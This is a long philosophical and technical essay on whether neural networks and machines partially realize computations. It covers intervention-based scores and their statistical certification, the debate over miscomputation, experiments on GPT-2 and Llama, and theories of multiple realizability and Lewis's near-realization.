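### Rare failures and certified scores

Random tests can easily miss a rare error. If H is wrong on a fraction p of interventions, the chance that n independent tests all miss the error is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, it takes about 3/p tests to bring this chance below 5%. That is about 30 tests if H is wrong in one case out of ten, and about 3,000 if it is wrong in one out of a thousand.

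Méloux and colleagues confirmed the pattern with Tracr, a tool that compiles a program directly into the weights of a transformer. Their program ranks the items in a list. The false H gives the first item the highest rank whenever it is really the smallest, which has probability 1/ℓ in a random list of length ℓ. They predicted that detecting the error would take about 2.5 × ℓ interventions, and the measurements closely matched this prediction for lists of 2 to 15 items. The number of interventions needed depended on how rare the error was, and the size of the transformer made no difference.

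For most of the benchmark, about 30 interventions were enough to separate good explanations from bad ones. This is encouraging, but it means the bad explanations failed often, so the figure doesn't carry over to explanations that fail only rarely.

Sampling also leaves uncertainty about the average itself. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats a score as an estimate of the average result over stated distributions of inputs and interventions. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula, estimating this average to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes at most 738 tests, and estimating it to within 1 point takes at most about 18,400.

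These figures assume that the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance. People often watch a score as it comes in and stop when it looks good, which makes an ordinary confidence interval too optimistic. Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, which give an interval for every sample size such that, with 95% probability, all of the intervals contain the true average. The researcher can therefore stop at any time. The method also lets the researcher test likely failures more often. If they make some intervention twice as often as the stated distribution would, each result counts half as much. This can uncover a rare error much faster than sampling from the stated distribution, provided that they have some idea where to look.

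Asiaee tried the method on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits and on simplified versions that keep only some of the 512 units in one layer. Each test swapped a random selection of the kept units between two images and checked whether the full and simplified networks still agreed. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best version with 256 units agreed with the original 99% of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify that the true figure was at least 90%. When each unit had a 50% chance, the same version agreed only 69% of the time. Both figures are correct, but calling this version a 99% match would be misleading because the score depends on how often units are swapped.

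Trying several candidates also makes a high score weaker evidence. A researcher who tries twenty layers and reports the best one has twenty chances of a lucky result. A simple correction is to allow each layer one-twentieth of the total permitted risk of error.

Asiaee states that a certificate covers only the estimate. It can't establish that the alignment is sensible or that the score measures the right thing. We could validly certify a near-perfect score for the untrained Pythia models.

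### What to report beside the score

A score can count as a degree of realization only if we know how much of it could have come from the alignment. The most direct check is to run the same search, with the same kind of map, on an untrained network of the same design and use its score as the baseline b in the rescaling formula. If a trained network scores 0.95 and an untrained one scores 0.80, the rescaled score is 0.75. For the untrained Pythia models, b is 1, so the formula is undefined and a perfect score for the trained model is no evidence that training produced the computation. It also helps to report the simplest kind of map that works, because in the largest Pythia model, simpler maps became sufficient as the model learned the task.

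Researchers should describe the interventions just as fully, including how they chose them, which of H's variables they set and which they compared, and how often swaps that should have changed the output did change it. They should say which low-level variables they left out, which of these they disturbed, and which they declared internal. They should also report how far the altered states were from ordinary ones and whether any normally silent units became active. They can check directly for parasite features by testing whether the part of the alignment that responds to the feature also affects the output in ordinary runs.

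Finally, researchers should report the score with an interval, the number of tests and the number of candidates they tried. The number of tests also limits how often H could be failing undetected. If 3,000 random interventions all match, we can be 95% confident that H fails on no more than about one in a thousand interventions of that kind. With these details, a score of 90% means that H predicts the effects of specified interventions 90% of the time under a specified alignment. A degree of realization has to be relative to both the interventions and the alignment, because changing either can move the score from near chance to near 100% for the same system.

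## When a system departs from the model, is it making errors or running a different computation?

A system that matches the model in 90% of cases may be running the model's computation with occasional slips, running it only on certain inputs, or running a different computation that usually gives the same answer. Further interventions can often distinguish these possibilities. But to call a departure an error, we also seem to need a standard for what the system ought to do.

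### Three machines that score 90%

Suppose H adds two digits from 0 to 9, each set by a dial. H stores each digit in its own register (a place to hold a number) and outputs the sum of the two registers. The dials have 100 possible settings, and each machine below matches H on 90 of them, at least on average.

- The erratic machine adds, but on every run it has a one-in-ten chance of giving an answer that is one too high.
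- The machine with a faulty dial adds correctly unless its second dial points to 7, which puts a 1 in the register. This spoils ten settings.
- The capped machine outputs the sum or 14, whichever is smaller. Ten settings have a sum of 15 or more.

| Test | H | Erratic machine | Faulty dial | Capped machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dials at 2 and 7 | 9 | 9, sometimes 10 | 3 | 9 |
| Dials at 9 and 9 | 18 | 18, sometimes 19 | 18 | 14 |
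| Registers set directly to 8 and 7 | 15 | 15, sometimes 16 | 15 | 14 |
| Score if the dials went up to 99 | 100% | 90% | 99% | 1.2% |

The simplest test is to repeat a setting that failed. The erratic machine has a 1% chance of failing on it twice more, while the other two fail every time. Turning one dial at a time then shows whether the failures depend on the second digit or on the sum. Larger numbers separate the machines most clearly, because with dials that run from 0 to 99, the capped machine would be right on only 120 of the 10,000 settings.

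We could also test rival models, but a perfect match is weak evidence that a machine is running a different computation, because we can always write a deterministic system's failures into its rule. "The sum or 14, whichever is smaller" matches the capped machine every time, and a rule with a special clause for 7 matches the machine with the faulty dial just as well. Setting the registers is more informative. Everything behind the faulty dial still adds correctly, so it is natural to say that this machine adds the wrong numbers. When the capped machine gives a wrong answer, its registers still hold the right numbers.

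### What makes a departure an error?

Philosophers call it "miscomputation" when a system computes, but wrongly. In *The Importance of Miscomputation*, Piccinini says that some miscomputations are malfunctions of the system and others come from mistakes by its designer, programmer or user. On his mechanistic account, a computer is a mechanism whose function is to compute, and anything with a function can fail to perform it. Fresco and Primiero's *Miscomputation* (2013) also treats malfunction as only one type of miscomputation, and separates errors of functioning from errors of design.

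By these standards, the capped machine may have nothing wrong with it. If its designer wanted a scoreboard for a game that ends at 14 points, it works correctly. If the designer wanted an adder and drew the output scale too short, it has an error of design. If the output wheel used to reach 18 but now jams, it has an error of functioning. The machine's present causal structure could be identical in all three cases, which differ in the machine's history or in what someone intended.

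Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, concludes that worn components, bad designs or programs, and power failures don't cause errors in the computation itself. Take an AND gate that receives 0 or 5 volts on each of two wires and gives a high output when the total exceeds 7.5 volts. If wear lowers that threshold to 2.5 volts, one high input is enough, and the gate now computes OR. Dewhurst grants that the component has malfunctioned, but argues that it computes OR correctly because it still responds to voltages as its structure dictates, which is all it ever did. If the design or the program was bad, the fault lies with a person. If the power fails, the system has stopped computing, so it can't be computing wrongly.

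Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, agrees about what such a gate computes but still calls the result a miscomputation. He holds that what a system computes depends only on its internal workings, while what it should compute depends on something outside it, such as a designer's intentions or the needs of the organism it belongs to. For example, a brain region miscomputes if a lesion makes it compute a different function from the one the animal needs to survive.

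This dispute is partly about words, and Dewhurst suspects that Tucker might accept restricting "computation" to what a system actually does. For partial scores, their agreement seems more important. Neither philosopher would say that the worn gate half-computes AND, even though it matches AND on two of the four possible inputs. A gate whose output is stuck at 0 scores higher, because it matches AND on three of the four, but Tucker would say that it computes nothing, because its inputs make no difference to its output.

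Tucker also shows how an external standard can distort the alignment. Suppose a device is designed to treat voltages up to 3 as 0 and voltages above 5 as 1, and to output 0 when both inputs are 1. After damage, it treats all voltages up to 6 alike. It receives 6 volts on both wires and outputs 3. Under the designer's alignment, this is correct, because two 1s produce a 0. But the device no longer distinguishes 6 volts from 3, so Tucker reads the same event as two 0s producing a 0. A score based on the designer's alignment would count this as a success, and an experimenter could expose the mistake by lowering both inputs to 3 volts and seeing no change in the output.

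Nothing in a gate's workings makes the high voltage a 1, either. If we read high as 0 and low as 1 at the inputs and the output, the worn gate computes AND again.

The meaning of internal states might supply the standard instead. Under the test that Geiger and colleagues adopt, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information in the task, and the state can be wrong about it. The second register normally carries the position of the second dial, and the adding mechanism uses it that way. So when the dial points to 7 and the register holds 1, we could say that the register misrepresents the dial, without mentioning a designer. But this dial always produces a 1 at 7, so someone could reply that a 1 in this register means "1 or 7". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Piccinini sees no obvious way to explain miscomputation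 as misrepresentation, while Dewhurst allows that people who think computation is always about something might explain some cases that way.

A separate question is whether a system needs a function to compute at all. In *Against computational perspectivalism*, Coelho Mollo says a theory of computation should allow for miscomputation, and notes that natural purposes are crucial to Piccinini's account. Piccinini can deny that the solar system computes because it has no function. Tucker, on his own account, may have to accept that it does. He sketches a compromise in which whether something computes depends on its purposes, and what it computes depends on its internal structure.

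### Competence and performance

We ordinarily say that a calculator with a loose battery still adds. Linguists make a similar allowance for speakers. In the 1960s, Noam Chomsky distinguished between competence, what a speaker knows of the language, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. Tiredness or a poor memory for long sentences affects performance but doesn't show that the speaker has a different grammar.

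Tucker sets performance errors aside for simplicity, but one of his examples helps explain them. A vase packed in foam is still fragile even though it doesn't break when dropped, because the foam only keeps the fragility from showing. Similarly, the erratic machine may have a stable disposition to add that a loose power connection sometimes masks. We can test this by securing the connection. If the slips stop and we haven't changed the registers or the adding mechanism, those parts could add all along.

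The repair has to leave the relevant parts unchanged, or the test is too easy to pass. We could "restore" the worn gate to AND by raising its threshold, but the threshold is the whole mechanism, so no intact part remains that could have been computing AND. For the capped machine, the result depends on what causes the cap. If the machine needs only a longer output wheel to reach 18, the limit was in its storage, as when a person can multiply large numbers on paper but not in their head. If a separate part compares each total with 14 and replaces anything larger, the cap is part of the procedure.

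We can say on causal grounds that a faulty calculator still adds if we can identify a part that adds and a separate cause of the failures. This requires some judgment about where one part ends and another begins, but it doesn't require a designer. But calling the calculator's answer wrong requires a standard that the causal facts don't provide.

The standard is less clear for brains than for calculators. Dewhurst takes up the philosopher Justin Garson's suggestion that many mental disorders are mismatches with the environment rather than malfunctions. A child may become aggressive to cope with an abusive home and later be diagnosed with conduct disorder in a safer one. If a model of typical social learning fits that child's brain poorly, the brain may be running a different but well-adapted computation.

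### Why nobody minds that a 1 is really 4.8 volts

Digital circuits are a familiar and widely accepted example of imperfect realization. The alignment assigns a range of voltages to each digit. A wire at 4.8 volts holds a 1, not 96% of a 1, because the next gate responds to it as it would to 5 volts. By Tucker's criterion, voltages count as the same digit if the system responds to them in the same way, so the voltages in a circuit can be inexact without making its digits inexact.

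Engineers also design gates so that their outputs are closer to the ideal voltages than their inputs need to be. A slightly weak signal comes out stronger, so small deviations don't build up over a long series of gates.

Some failures remain whatever ranges we choose, such as when a particle of radiation flips a stored bit. We count this as a performance error because it is rare, has an identifiable cause outside the circuit's normal operation, and leaves the gates working as before. The erratic machine's slips might also count as performance errors, though one in ten is far more than we would tolerate in a computer. The capped machine also scores 90%, but that alone doesn't make its wrong answers performance errors.

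### Matching fully on some inputs

The machine with the faulty dial realizes addition perfectly on 90 settings and not at all on the others, which is different from realizing it 90% well on every setting. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) look for this kind of structure in a trained network. They ask whether an alignment that succeeds on 70% of swaps is mostly right, or whether the high-level model could be a completely misleading account of the network.

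They trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, until it could correctly answer all 1,000 problems that add three whole numbers from 1 to 10. Each candidate for H has one internal variable, which holds one of the three numbers (X, Y or Z), the sum of two of them, or the sum of all three. If the variable is X + Y, copying its value, 8, from 3 + 5 + 7 into 4 + 2 + 8 should change the answer from 14 to 16. The candidate that holds the full sum is trivial, because confirming it would show only that the network has the answer.

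Distributed alignment search located the separate numbers in the first four of the network's 12 layers. By layer 11, only the full sum was left. In between, every candidate except the trivial one fitted partially. X + Y fitted better than the other two pairs, probably because GPT-2 processes its input from left to right and has no access to Z when it processes Y.

A combined model assigns different inputs to different candidates. For example, the network might add X and Y first when X is small, add Y and Z first when X is of middling size, and add all three at once when X is large. To find such a division, Pîslar and colleagues

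1. test each candidate on swaps in both directions between every pair of inputs;
2. choose a minimum accuracy, such as 100% or 90%;
3. for each candidate, start with the inputs that match most often and keep adding inputs while the average accuracy within the set stays above the minimum;
4. keep the largest set, remove its inputs, and repeat with the rest;
5. give any leftover inputs to the trivial candidate.

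The share of inputs that a non-trivial candidate covers measures how strong the hypothesis is. Assigning every input to the trivial candidate guarantees perfect accuracy but leaves no inputs covered by a non-trivial one, much like a one-state model with zero error. In layer 7, combined models covered more inputs than single ones when the minimum accuracy was between 90% and 100%, but not when it was 80%.

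The second task was to evaluate logical formulas such as "not (not X and Y)", with 64 possible inputs. The network could work from the inside out, or it could first apply De Morgan's laws, which turn that formula into "X or not Y". In layer 10, single candidates covered at most 50% of inputs at perfect accuracy, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When the required accuracy was lowered to 80%, every model covered all inputs, so that threshold couldn't distinguish between the candidates.

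The coverage figures need a baseline, just as accuracy does. Suppose H's variable has two values, and we keep only the inputs on which it has one of them. No swap within that set should change the answer, so an alignment that does nothing passes every test. If the two values are equally common, this covers 50% of inputs. Doing the same with a second variable on the remaining half raises coverage to 75%, and another round raises it to 87.5%. The searches may not have found such sets, but the figures for the logic task are hard to interpret without ruling this out. The 2021 study of BERT avoided the problem by requiring each set to include a swap that should change the output. The problem is smaller for the addition task, because the largest set on which X + Y stays the same contains only 10% of the inputs.

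A division of the inputs is also more convincing if we can state it without listing them. Someone else can test "every setting except 7 on the second dial", but a list of 56 formulas that a search selected for their success might describe only those 56. For the erratic machine, a search could always collect the settings that happened to succeed, but they would not all succeed when someone ran them again.

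### Predicting what happens on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues argue that a good attribution should let us predict what a system will do in circumstances we haven't yet observed. We see only a small sample of behavior, and the tasks that interest us are open-ended. Suppose a child correctly compares pairs of shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying the child uses the three-gate circuit. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the same circuit should work for shapes and arrows. If the child fails with arrows, the original test didn't establish the general ability, and the internal state we took to mean "same" means at most "same" within a narrower range.

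The prediction also depends on the alignment. It holds only if the child's own processing puts "same direction" into the state that previously held "same expression", which is unlikely if that state exists only under a contrived translation.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing a network's internal variables helps predict when it will answer correctly. They gave Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct five tasks, including the price comparison that Wu and colleagues had studied in Alpaca. They located the variables on familiar inputs, then changed a detail of the inputs that shouldn't matter, such as the currency format or the language of people's names.

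Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, takes the variable's value from the model's run on a new input and copies it into runs on familiar inputs that the model answered correctly. If the outputs change as H predicts for that value, the method forecasts that the model's answer to the new input is right. The usual alternative relies on the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer.

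The table compares the two methods on some of the altered tasks. The AUC is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. When the confidence method has several versions, the table shows the best one.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy, before and after | AUC, confidence | AUC, counterfactual simulation |
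|---|---|---|---|
| Price in a range, new currency format | 96%, 91% | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Who receives an object, names from another language | 98%, 83% | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Factual recall, different worked examples | 90%, 78% | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions, distracting text | 65%, 55% | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten altered settings, and its average AUC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. It did less well on the exam questions, which cover many subjects and share little except their multiple-choice format. On the unaltered ones, confidence was slightly better, at 0.81 against 0.79. We should expect roughly this if the method depends on having a good H, since no single algorithm answers questions in both international law and abstract algebra.

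The results fit the idea that a network can realize an algorithm on some inputs and not on others. The network usually answers correctly when the variable has its expected effects and is wrong more often when it doesn't. An average accuracy over all inputs would hide this difference.

Huang and colleagues found that alignments with higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but this relationship did not hold as IIA approached 100%. Some variables in early layers had near-perfect IIA but were poor predictors, probably because the network computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Similarly, the capped machine's registers hold the right numbers even when its output is wrong. If two alignments have similar IIA, the researchers suggest preferring the one that predicts behavior better.

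Predicting which wrong answer a system will give is a stronger test of which computation it runs than predicting whether its answer will be right. When the capped machine's dials are at 40 and 50, "the sum or 14, whichever is smaller" predicts 14, while "addition, with errors 10% of the time" doesn't predict any particular wrong answer.

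## Does multiple realizability become a matter of degree?

The capped adder and the adder with the faulty dial work differently, and each matches addition on 90 of its 100 settings. If this makes addition multiply realizable "to a degree", it isn't clear what that degree would measure.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Mark Couch (2004) separated a claim of multiple realization into two parts. The physical states must differ in type, and the functional properties must be identical in type. If realization can be approximate, both parts can vary by degree, because each system can fit H more or less closely and the systems can differ more or less from each other.

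### Fit and difference

The table takes the three-gate circuit as H.

| | Two systems built alike | Two systems built differently |
|---|---|---|
| Both match H exactly | Two identical boards of logic gates | A board of logic gates and the hand-built network |
| Both match H on 80% of interventions | Two boards with the same fault | A faulty board and a half-trained network |

The top right cell is a full case of multiple realization. Moving down makes the fit worse, and moving left makes the difference between the systems smaller. "Multiply realized to a degree" could describe either change. The bottom left cell isn't multiple realization, because it contains only one kind of system.

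Two physical systems can become more different from each other while both continue to fit the same computation equally well. *Computation and Multiple Realizability*, by Miłkowski, compares two IBM mainframes, the 709 and the 7090, which share a logical diagram and run the same software. The 709 uses vacuum tubes and the 7090 uses transistors. Miłkowski points out that a hybrid could have some subsystems of each kind, given a suitable interface between them. If engineers converted a 709 to transistors one subsystem at a time, it would differ more and more from the original but would match the logical diagram at every stage.

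Sometimes fit and difference both vary in the same case. In a well-known experiment, researchers redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the auditory cortex, and the animals could still see to some extent. Polger (2024), in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, reports two doubts about whether this is multiple realization. The first concerns fit, since the rewired ferrets saw much less well than ordinary ones. The second concerns difference, since their auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex.

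Combining the fit score and the difference score into a single figure would hide which of them was low. If we multiplied them, a fit of 80% and a difference of 50% would give the same result as a fit of 40% and a difference of 100%. But the first pair of systems would be fairly good versions of the circuit, while the second pair would be very different from each other and match the circuit poorly.

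### Coarse descriptions of minds and fine descriptions of brains

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that much apparent multiple realization comes from describing mental states and brain states at different grains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of the argument, philosophers tend to describe mental states coarsely, so that states in two species count as the same if their inputs and outputs are loosely similar, but describe brain states so finely that small differences make them distinct. For example, hunger looks multiply realized if we define it as whatever makes an animal look for food but treat every difference between nervous systems as a difference in brain state. Bechtel and Mundale say that mental and neural types match across species when both are described at the same grain. Their evidence is research on vision, which relies on mechanisms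 that different species share.

Other critics have asked which physical differences make two realizations distinct. Polger defines multiple realizability as the realization of one cognitive kind by "relevantly different" physical realizers. Lawrence Shapiro argues that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one aren't two realizations of a corkscrew, because the metal makes no difference to how they remove corks. He then poses a dilemma. If two realizers share the causal properties that matter to the function, they are not distinct realizations. If they share few of them, hardly any interesting generalizations cover both, leaving only truths such as "all mousetraps can catch mice".

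A related dispute is whether describing a system coarsely is enough to make it multiply realizable. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, treats levels of description as many-to-one maps between states and calls multiple realizability "constitutive of what it means to describe a system at a coarser grain". Polger and Shapiro, in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, deny that leaving out detail is enough. Water does not become multiply realizable when someone describes it as the stuff that fills the oceans.

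Polger and Shapiro seem right if multiple realizability requires relevant differences between realizers. A many-to-one map guarantees only that several states count as the same state. For example, 4.8 volts and 5 volts both count as a 1, but they affect the next gate in the same way, so they aren't relevantly different realizers.

Miłkowski argues that even the two IBM machines fail the test, although they look like a textbook case. He considers five things that "the same computational function" could mean. If it includes speed, the functions differ, because the tube machine is six times slower. The other four are the formal model of the computation, the mathematical function from inputs to outputs, the sequence of steps, and the connections to other devices. The functions match on each of these, but using any of them means ignoring differences like speed. At that level of detail, he says,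 the difference between tubes and transistors matters no more than an extra thread on a corkscrew. He does accept one case of multiple realization as genuine, that of an Intel computer emulating a PowerPC computer, because the Intel machine needs a good deal of extra organization to do so.

Miłkowski concludes that multiple realizability depends on our interests, because they determine which function we ascribe to a system. He adds that an ascription can still be false. He prefers to speak of "substrate neutrality", which means only that a computational organization survives certain physical changes.

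His verdict on the IBMs is debatable, since tubes and transistors control currents in quite different ways. We could use causal models to measure the difference instead of ruling on it. We would start from H, add detail one level at a time, and check whether a single model still fits both systems. The further down they share a model, the less they differ. The IBMs would share models down to their logical diagram and differ only inside the components. The board of logic gates and the hand-built network would stop sharing models immediately below the three-gate circuit, because the network's next level consists of sums and differences that the board doesn't compute. None of these philosophers proposes this measure. It is an inference from the definition of abstraction, and its result depends on the order in which we add detail.

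Ross (2020), in *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective*, argues that interests don't settle everything. The philosopher Elliott Sober had claimed that choosing between a general explanation and a detailed one is partly a matter of taste. Ross replies with one of Sober's own examples, smoking and lung cancer. Cigarettes can contain different carcinogens, each able to cause the disease without the others. The particular carcinogen is a good explanation of a single patient's cancer. Across the whole population, however, removing one carcinogen prevents only some of the cases, whereas stopping smoking prevents most of them, so smoking has a broader "scope" of control. Our interests determine whether we ask about the patient or the population, but not which cause controls more of the cases.

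Scope comes in degrees, which suggests a way to measure how much a case of multiple realization matters. Suppose ten carcinogens each cause a tenth of the cases. An explanation that mentions only one of them covers 10% of the cases. If one carcinogen caused 95%, naming it would be almost as good as naming smoking, even though smoking would still have ten realizers. Ross doesn't offer this as a measure of multiple realizability, but it follows naturally from her account.

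### Coarser models fit more systems

Grain affects fit as well as difference. Suppose H′ is an exact abstraction of H that merges some of H's values. Merging values can make a wrong answer count as right, but not the reverse, so a system fits H′ at least as well as it fits H. The earlier result about chains of models gives the same conclusion for worst-case error when translation never increases distances, because the step from H to H′ adds no error.

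This holds only if H′ is an exact abstraction of H. Rounding to tens increased the adder's error because rounded addition loses carried digits, so it isn't an exact abstraction of addition.

The three imperfect adders show the effect. The erratic machine's answer is one too high on a tenth of its runs, the faulty dial turns a 7 into a 1, and the capped machine never outputs more than 14. The table shows how often each adder matches models that record different things about the sum.

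| What the model records | Erratic machine | Faulty dial | Capped machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact sum | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Whether the sum is 10 or more | 99% | 94% | 100% |
| Whether the sum is odd or even | 90% | 100% | 94% |
| Nothing (one possible answer) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If we require a match of at least 95%, none of the machines realizes addition. Two realize the model that detects sums of 10 or more, one realizes the model that tells odd from even, and all three realize the model that records nothing. The two models in the middle rows are equally coarse, since each has two answers, but different sets of machines realize them. Whether a machine realizes a model depends on whether the model drops the distinctions that the machine gets wrong.

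Someone who wants to find more multiple realization can therefore make H coarser, so that more systems fit it, or describe the hardware more finely, so that those systems look more different. Bechtel and Mundale objected to doing both at once. They wrote twenty years before Beckers and colleagues defined the error of an approximate abstraction, so the connection with error is an inference, not part of their argument. It suggests choosing H before looking at the systems and reporting how many distinctions H makes.

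### Realization as a quantity

Suppose we have fixed H and a system matches it on 90% of interventions. There are at least four views about whether the system realizes H. The view that a close enough match is sufficient comes from the philosopher David Lewis, although he applied it to the meanings of words. The other three are reconstructions from the formal work and the debate about multiple realizability. None of the writers discussed here presents all four as rivals.

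On the simplest view, realization itself comes in degrees, and abstraction error measures them. Science has many similar cases, such as the ideal gas law, which Beckers and colleagues mention. It describes real gases only approximately but is extremely useful for understanding and controlling them, and nobody needs to know the exact pressure at which it stops applying. Similarly, a network improves gradually during training, and any line between "does not realize H" and "realizes H" would look arbitrary. The degrees are also informative, since Huang and colleagues found that alignments with higher accuracy were generally better at predicting when a language model would answer correctly. On this view, the thesis of multiple realizability becomes the claim that very different systems can all realize H to a high degree.

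But something can be close to a thing without being that thing to a degree. The number 7.01 is close to a prime, but it isn't mostly prime. Similarly, no one would say that the gate stuck at 0 computes three-quarters of AND, even though its output matches AND's on three of the four inputs.

A second difficulty is that there is no single measure of error to use as the degree of realization. The average error and the worst-case error can rank two systems in opposite orders. A defender could reply that temperature also has several scales, but Celsius and Fahrenheit always agree about which of two objects is hotter.

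### An exact fit to some other model

On another view, realization is all-or-nothing. A system that fits H imperfectly doesn't realize H, but it exactly realizes some other model, H′, and only the resemblance between H and H′ comes in degrees. The capped machine exactly realizes "the sum or 14, whichever is smaller", as well as the coarser model that records only whether the sum is 10 or more. The erratic machine exactly realizes a noisy model that gives the sum with probability 0.9 and one more than the sum with probability 0.1.

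This view needs no threshold, and it explains why 7.01 isn't mostly prime. It also gives researchers a reason to find out what a system does when it departs from H, instead of dismissing the departures as error.

But it makes multiple realization rarer, rather than a matter of degree, when we apply it to pairs of systems. The capped machine and the machine with the faulty dial each have their own H′. To find a computation that both realize exactly, we have to merge answers until neither machine's failures make a difference. The most detailed model of the dials and the answer that survives this merging shows whether the sum is 1, 7 or 13, but doesn't distinguish a sum of 4 from a sum of 18. Nobody would have proposed it as a computation worth studying. Shapiro's dilemma returns, because the only generalizations that hold exactly of both machines are not very interesting.

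The view also assumes that a suitable H′ exists, but there may be none if H′ has to keep the variables of H. In Beckers and colleagues' example of a three-bit chain, H merges the two ends into Y₁, and an exact match would need a causal loop between Y₁ and the middle bit, Y₂.

Changing the variables produces an exact model, but this has drawbacks. If we split Y₁ back into the two ends of the chain, the exact model is just the chain itself. If we drop the far end, the exact model is one bit copying another, which omits the effect that H got wrong.

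Alternatively, we can keep the variables and allow the loop. Let the first part of Y₁ copy the outside factor, the second part copy Y₂, and Y₂ copy the first part of Y₁. The two variables now depend on each other, but every permitted intervention still has only one possible result, which always matches the chain. We infer this repair from the example. It doesn't contradict Beckers and colleagues, who consider only models without loops. As Geiger and colleagues note, the general theory of causal abstraction doesn't need that restriction. This case therefore doesn't refute the view, though H′ now has feedback, unlike H.

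A more general way to save the view is to translate the whole system into new variables. Geiger and colleagues state that every translation of a system is exact, given a suitable choice of what counts as an intervention. An exact model is therefore always available, but this makes the view trivial, since any system exactly realizes a full description of itself. Unrestricted translations could also undermine the distinction between H and H′. Sutter and colleagues prove that a network that solves H's task will almost always fit H exactly under some translation, so an imperfect fit would show only that we had chosen the wrong translation.

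Noise raises a different problem, because an exact model of a noisy system may be too specific to be multiply realizable. The noisy model of the erratic machine is exact only if the chance of a slip is always one in ten. If slips are more common in a warm room, an exact model needs a variable for temperature, and perhaps others for humidity and wear. For a brain, we might have to keep adding variables until the model described only that brain on that day. Philosophers met a similar difficulty when they tried to save the identity of mental and neural states by restricting it to particular species. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the restriction can narrow in the extreme case to one individual at one time.

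### Near enough, with a vague boundary

Lewis's view lies between these two. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), Lewis asks what the new terms of a scientific theory refer to. He treats the theory as the claim that certain things, whatever they are, play certain roles. Things that make this claim true "realize" the theory. A near-realization makes true only a slightly weaker or slightly corrected version of it. Chemists once thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. Nothing comes close to realizing that theory, so "phlogiston" refers to nothing.

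Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, illustrates the idea with a detective who explains how X, Y and Z murdered Mr. Body. The story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, except that the detective says Y went to the attic at 11:17 when the right time was 11:37. Strictly speaking, the story is true of nobody, but we would still conclude that X is Plum. Lewis's rule is that the names refer to the nearest realization, if it is near enough and no other is equally near. He calls near-realization "hard to analyze, but easy to understand".

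Lewis applies the same idea to the mind. The theory here consists of everyday truisms about how mental states, perceptions and behavior cause one another, and he requires only that most of them hold, to allow for a few mistakes. The state that plays the role of pain may differ between species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this with his comparison to a lottery, which has only one winning number each week, though the number can change from week to week.

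Lewis later accepts, in *Reduction of Mind* (1994), that the boundary is vague. A state can deserve the name "pain" imperfectly but well enough, and there may be no exact standard for "well enough". He compares this with the line between simmering and boiling. He also thinks it may be indeterminate whether "dephlogisticated air", a term from the phlogiston theory, refers to oxygen or to nothing.

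To extend this to computation, we can say that a system realizes H if H is near enough to being true of it. Multiple realizability then remains a yes-or-no matter with borderline cases. The extension is an inference, but it suits Lewis's account, which allows that some claims may be so central that breaking them rules out even a near-realization. His tentative example is the reliability of introspection. We could likewise treat the claim that each input can affect the output as central to AND. The stuck gate would then fail to realize AND, despite matching it on three of the four input combinations.

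A machine can be near in this sense and still have a high error. H consists of three main claims about an adding machine: the first register holds the first digit, the second register holds the second, and the output is their sum. Only the last claim is false of the capped machine, whether its dials go up to 9 or to 99, but its score is 90% with the smaller dials and 1.2% with the larger ones. So someone who counts true claims could disagree with someone who counts correct answers about whether the machine is near enough to an adder.

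Lewis also suggested in 1970 that we could replace a theory with a weaker one that its near-realizations realize exactly. Similarly, a system either meets or doesn't meet the condition "matches H on at least 95% of these interventions". This brings his view close to the all-or-nothing one, but the condition limits departures from H and doesn't specify what the system does instead. It also makes the boundary more precise than his later account requires.

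Lewis's rule about ties matters for neural networks, where two alignments may score equally well but assign the same variable of H to different parts. Under his 1972 rule, neither part would be that variable. In 1994 he leaned towards saying that a name with two equally good candidates is ambiguous. This later view seems more sensible for networks, which may well store the same information twice.

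One objection is that the account doesn't specify which claims matter. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, says the main puzzle about theoretical definitions is that nothing seems to decide which assumptions belong to them. Lewis (1997), in *Naming the Colours*, sets some limits for color, for instance that a theory on which colors do not exist has compromised too much. But such examples don't give a general rule.

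Another objection is that one system can be near enough to two models that contradict each other. If a 90% match is enough, the capped machine realizes both addition and addition with a cap, although the two give different answers for ten settings. We could say that a system realizes only the nearest model, but then the capped machine no longer realizes addition, and a detailed enough model would always replace H. Nearness also isn't transitive, so two systems that are each near enough to H may not be near enough to each other.

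### Good enough for a purpose

On the remaining view, fit comes in degrees, and the purpose determines how much is enough. Engineers work this way. Miłkowski notes that a laptop accepts any memory chip that meets the motherboard's specification within a certain tolerance. The capped adder adds two dice without error, since they never total more than 12, but it is useless for bookkeeping. Beckers and colleagues' definitions leave room for purposes, because the allowed interventions can exclude those that are impossible to carry out or don't interest the modeler. A purpose can also settle which errors are serious and whether to measure the average or the worst case, which makes an error figure much less arbitrary.

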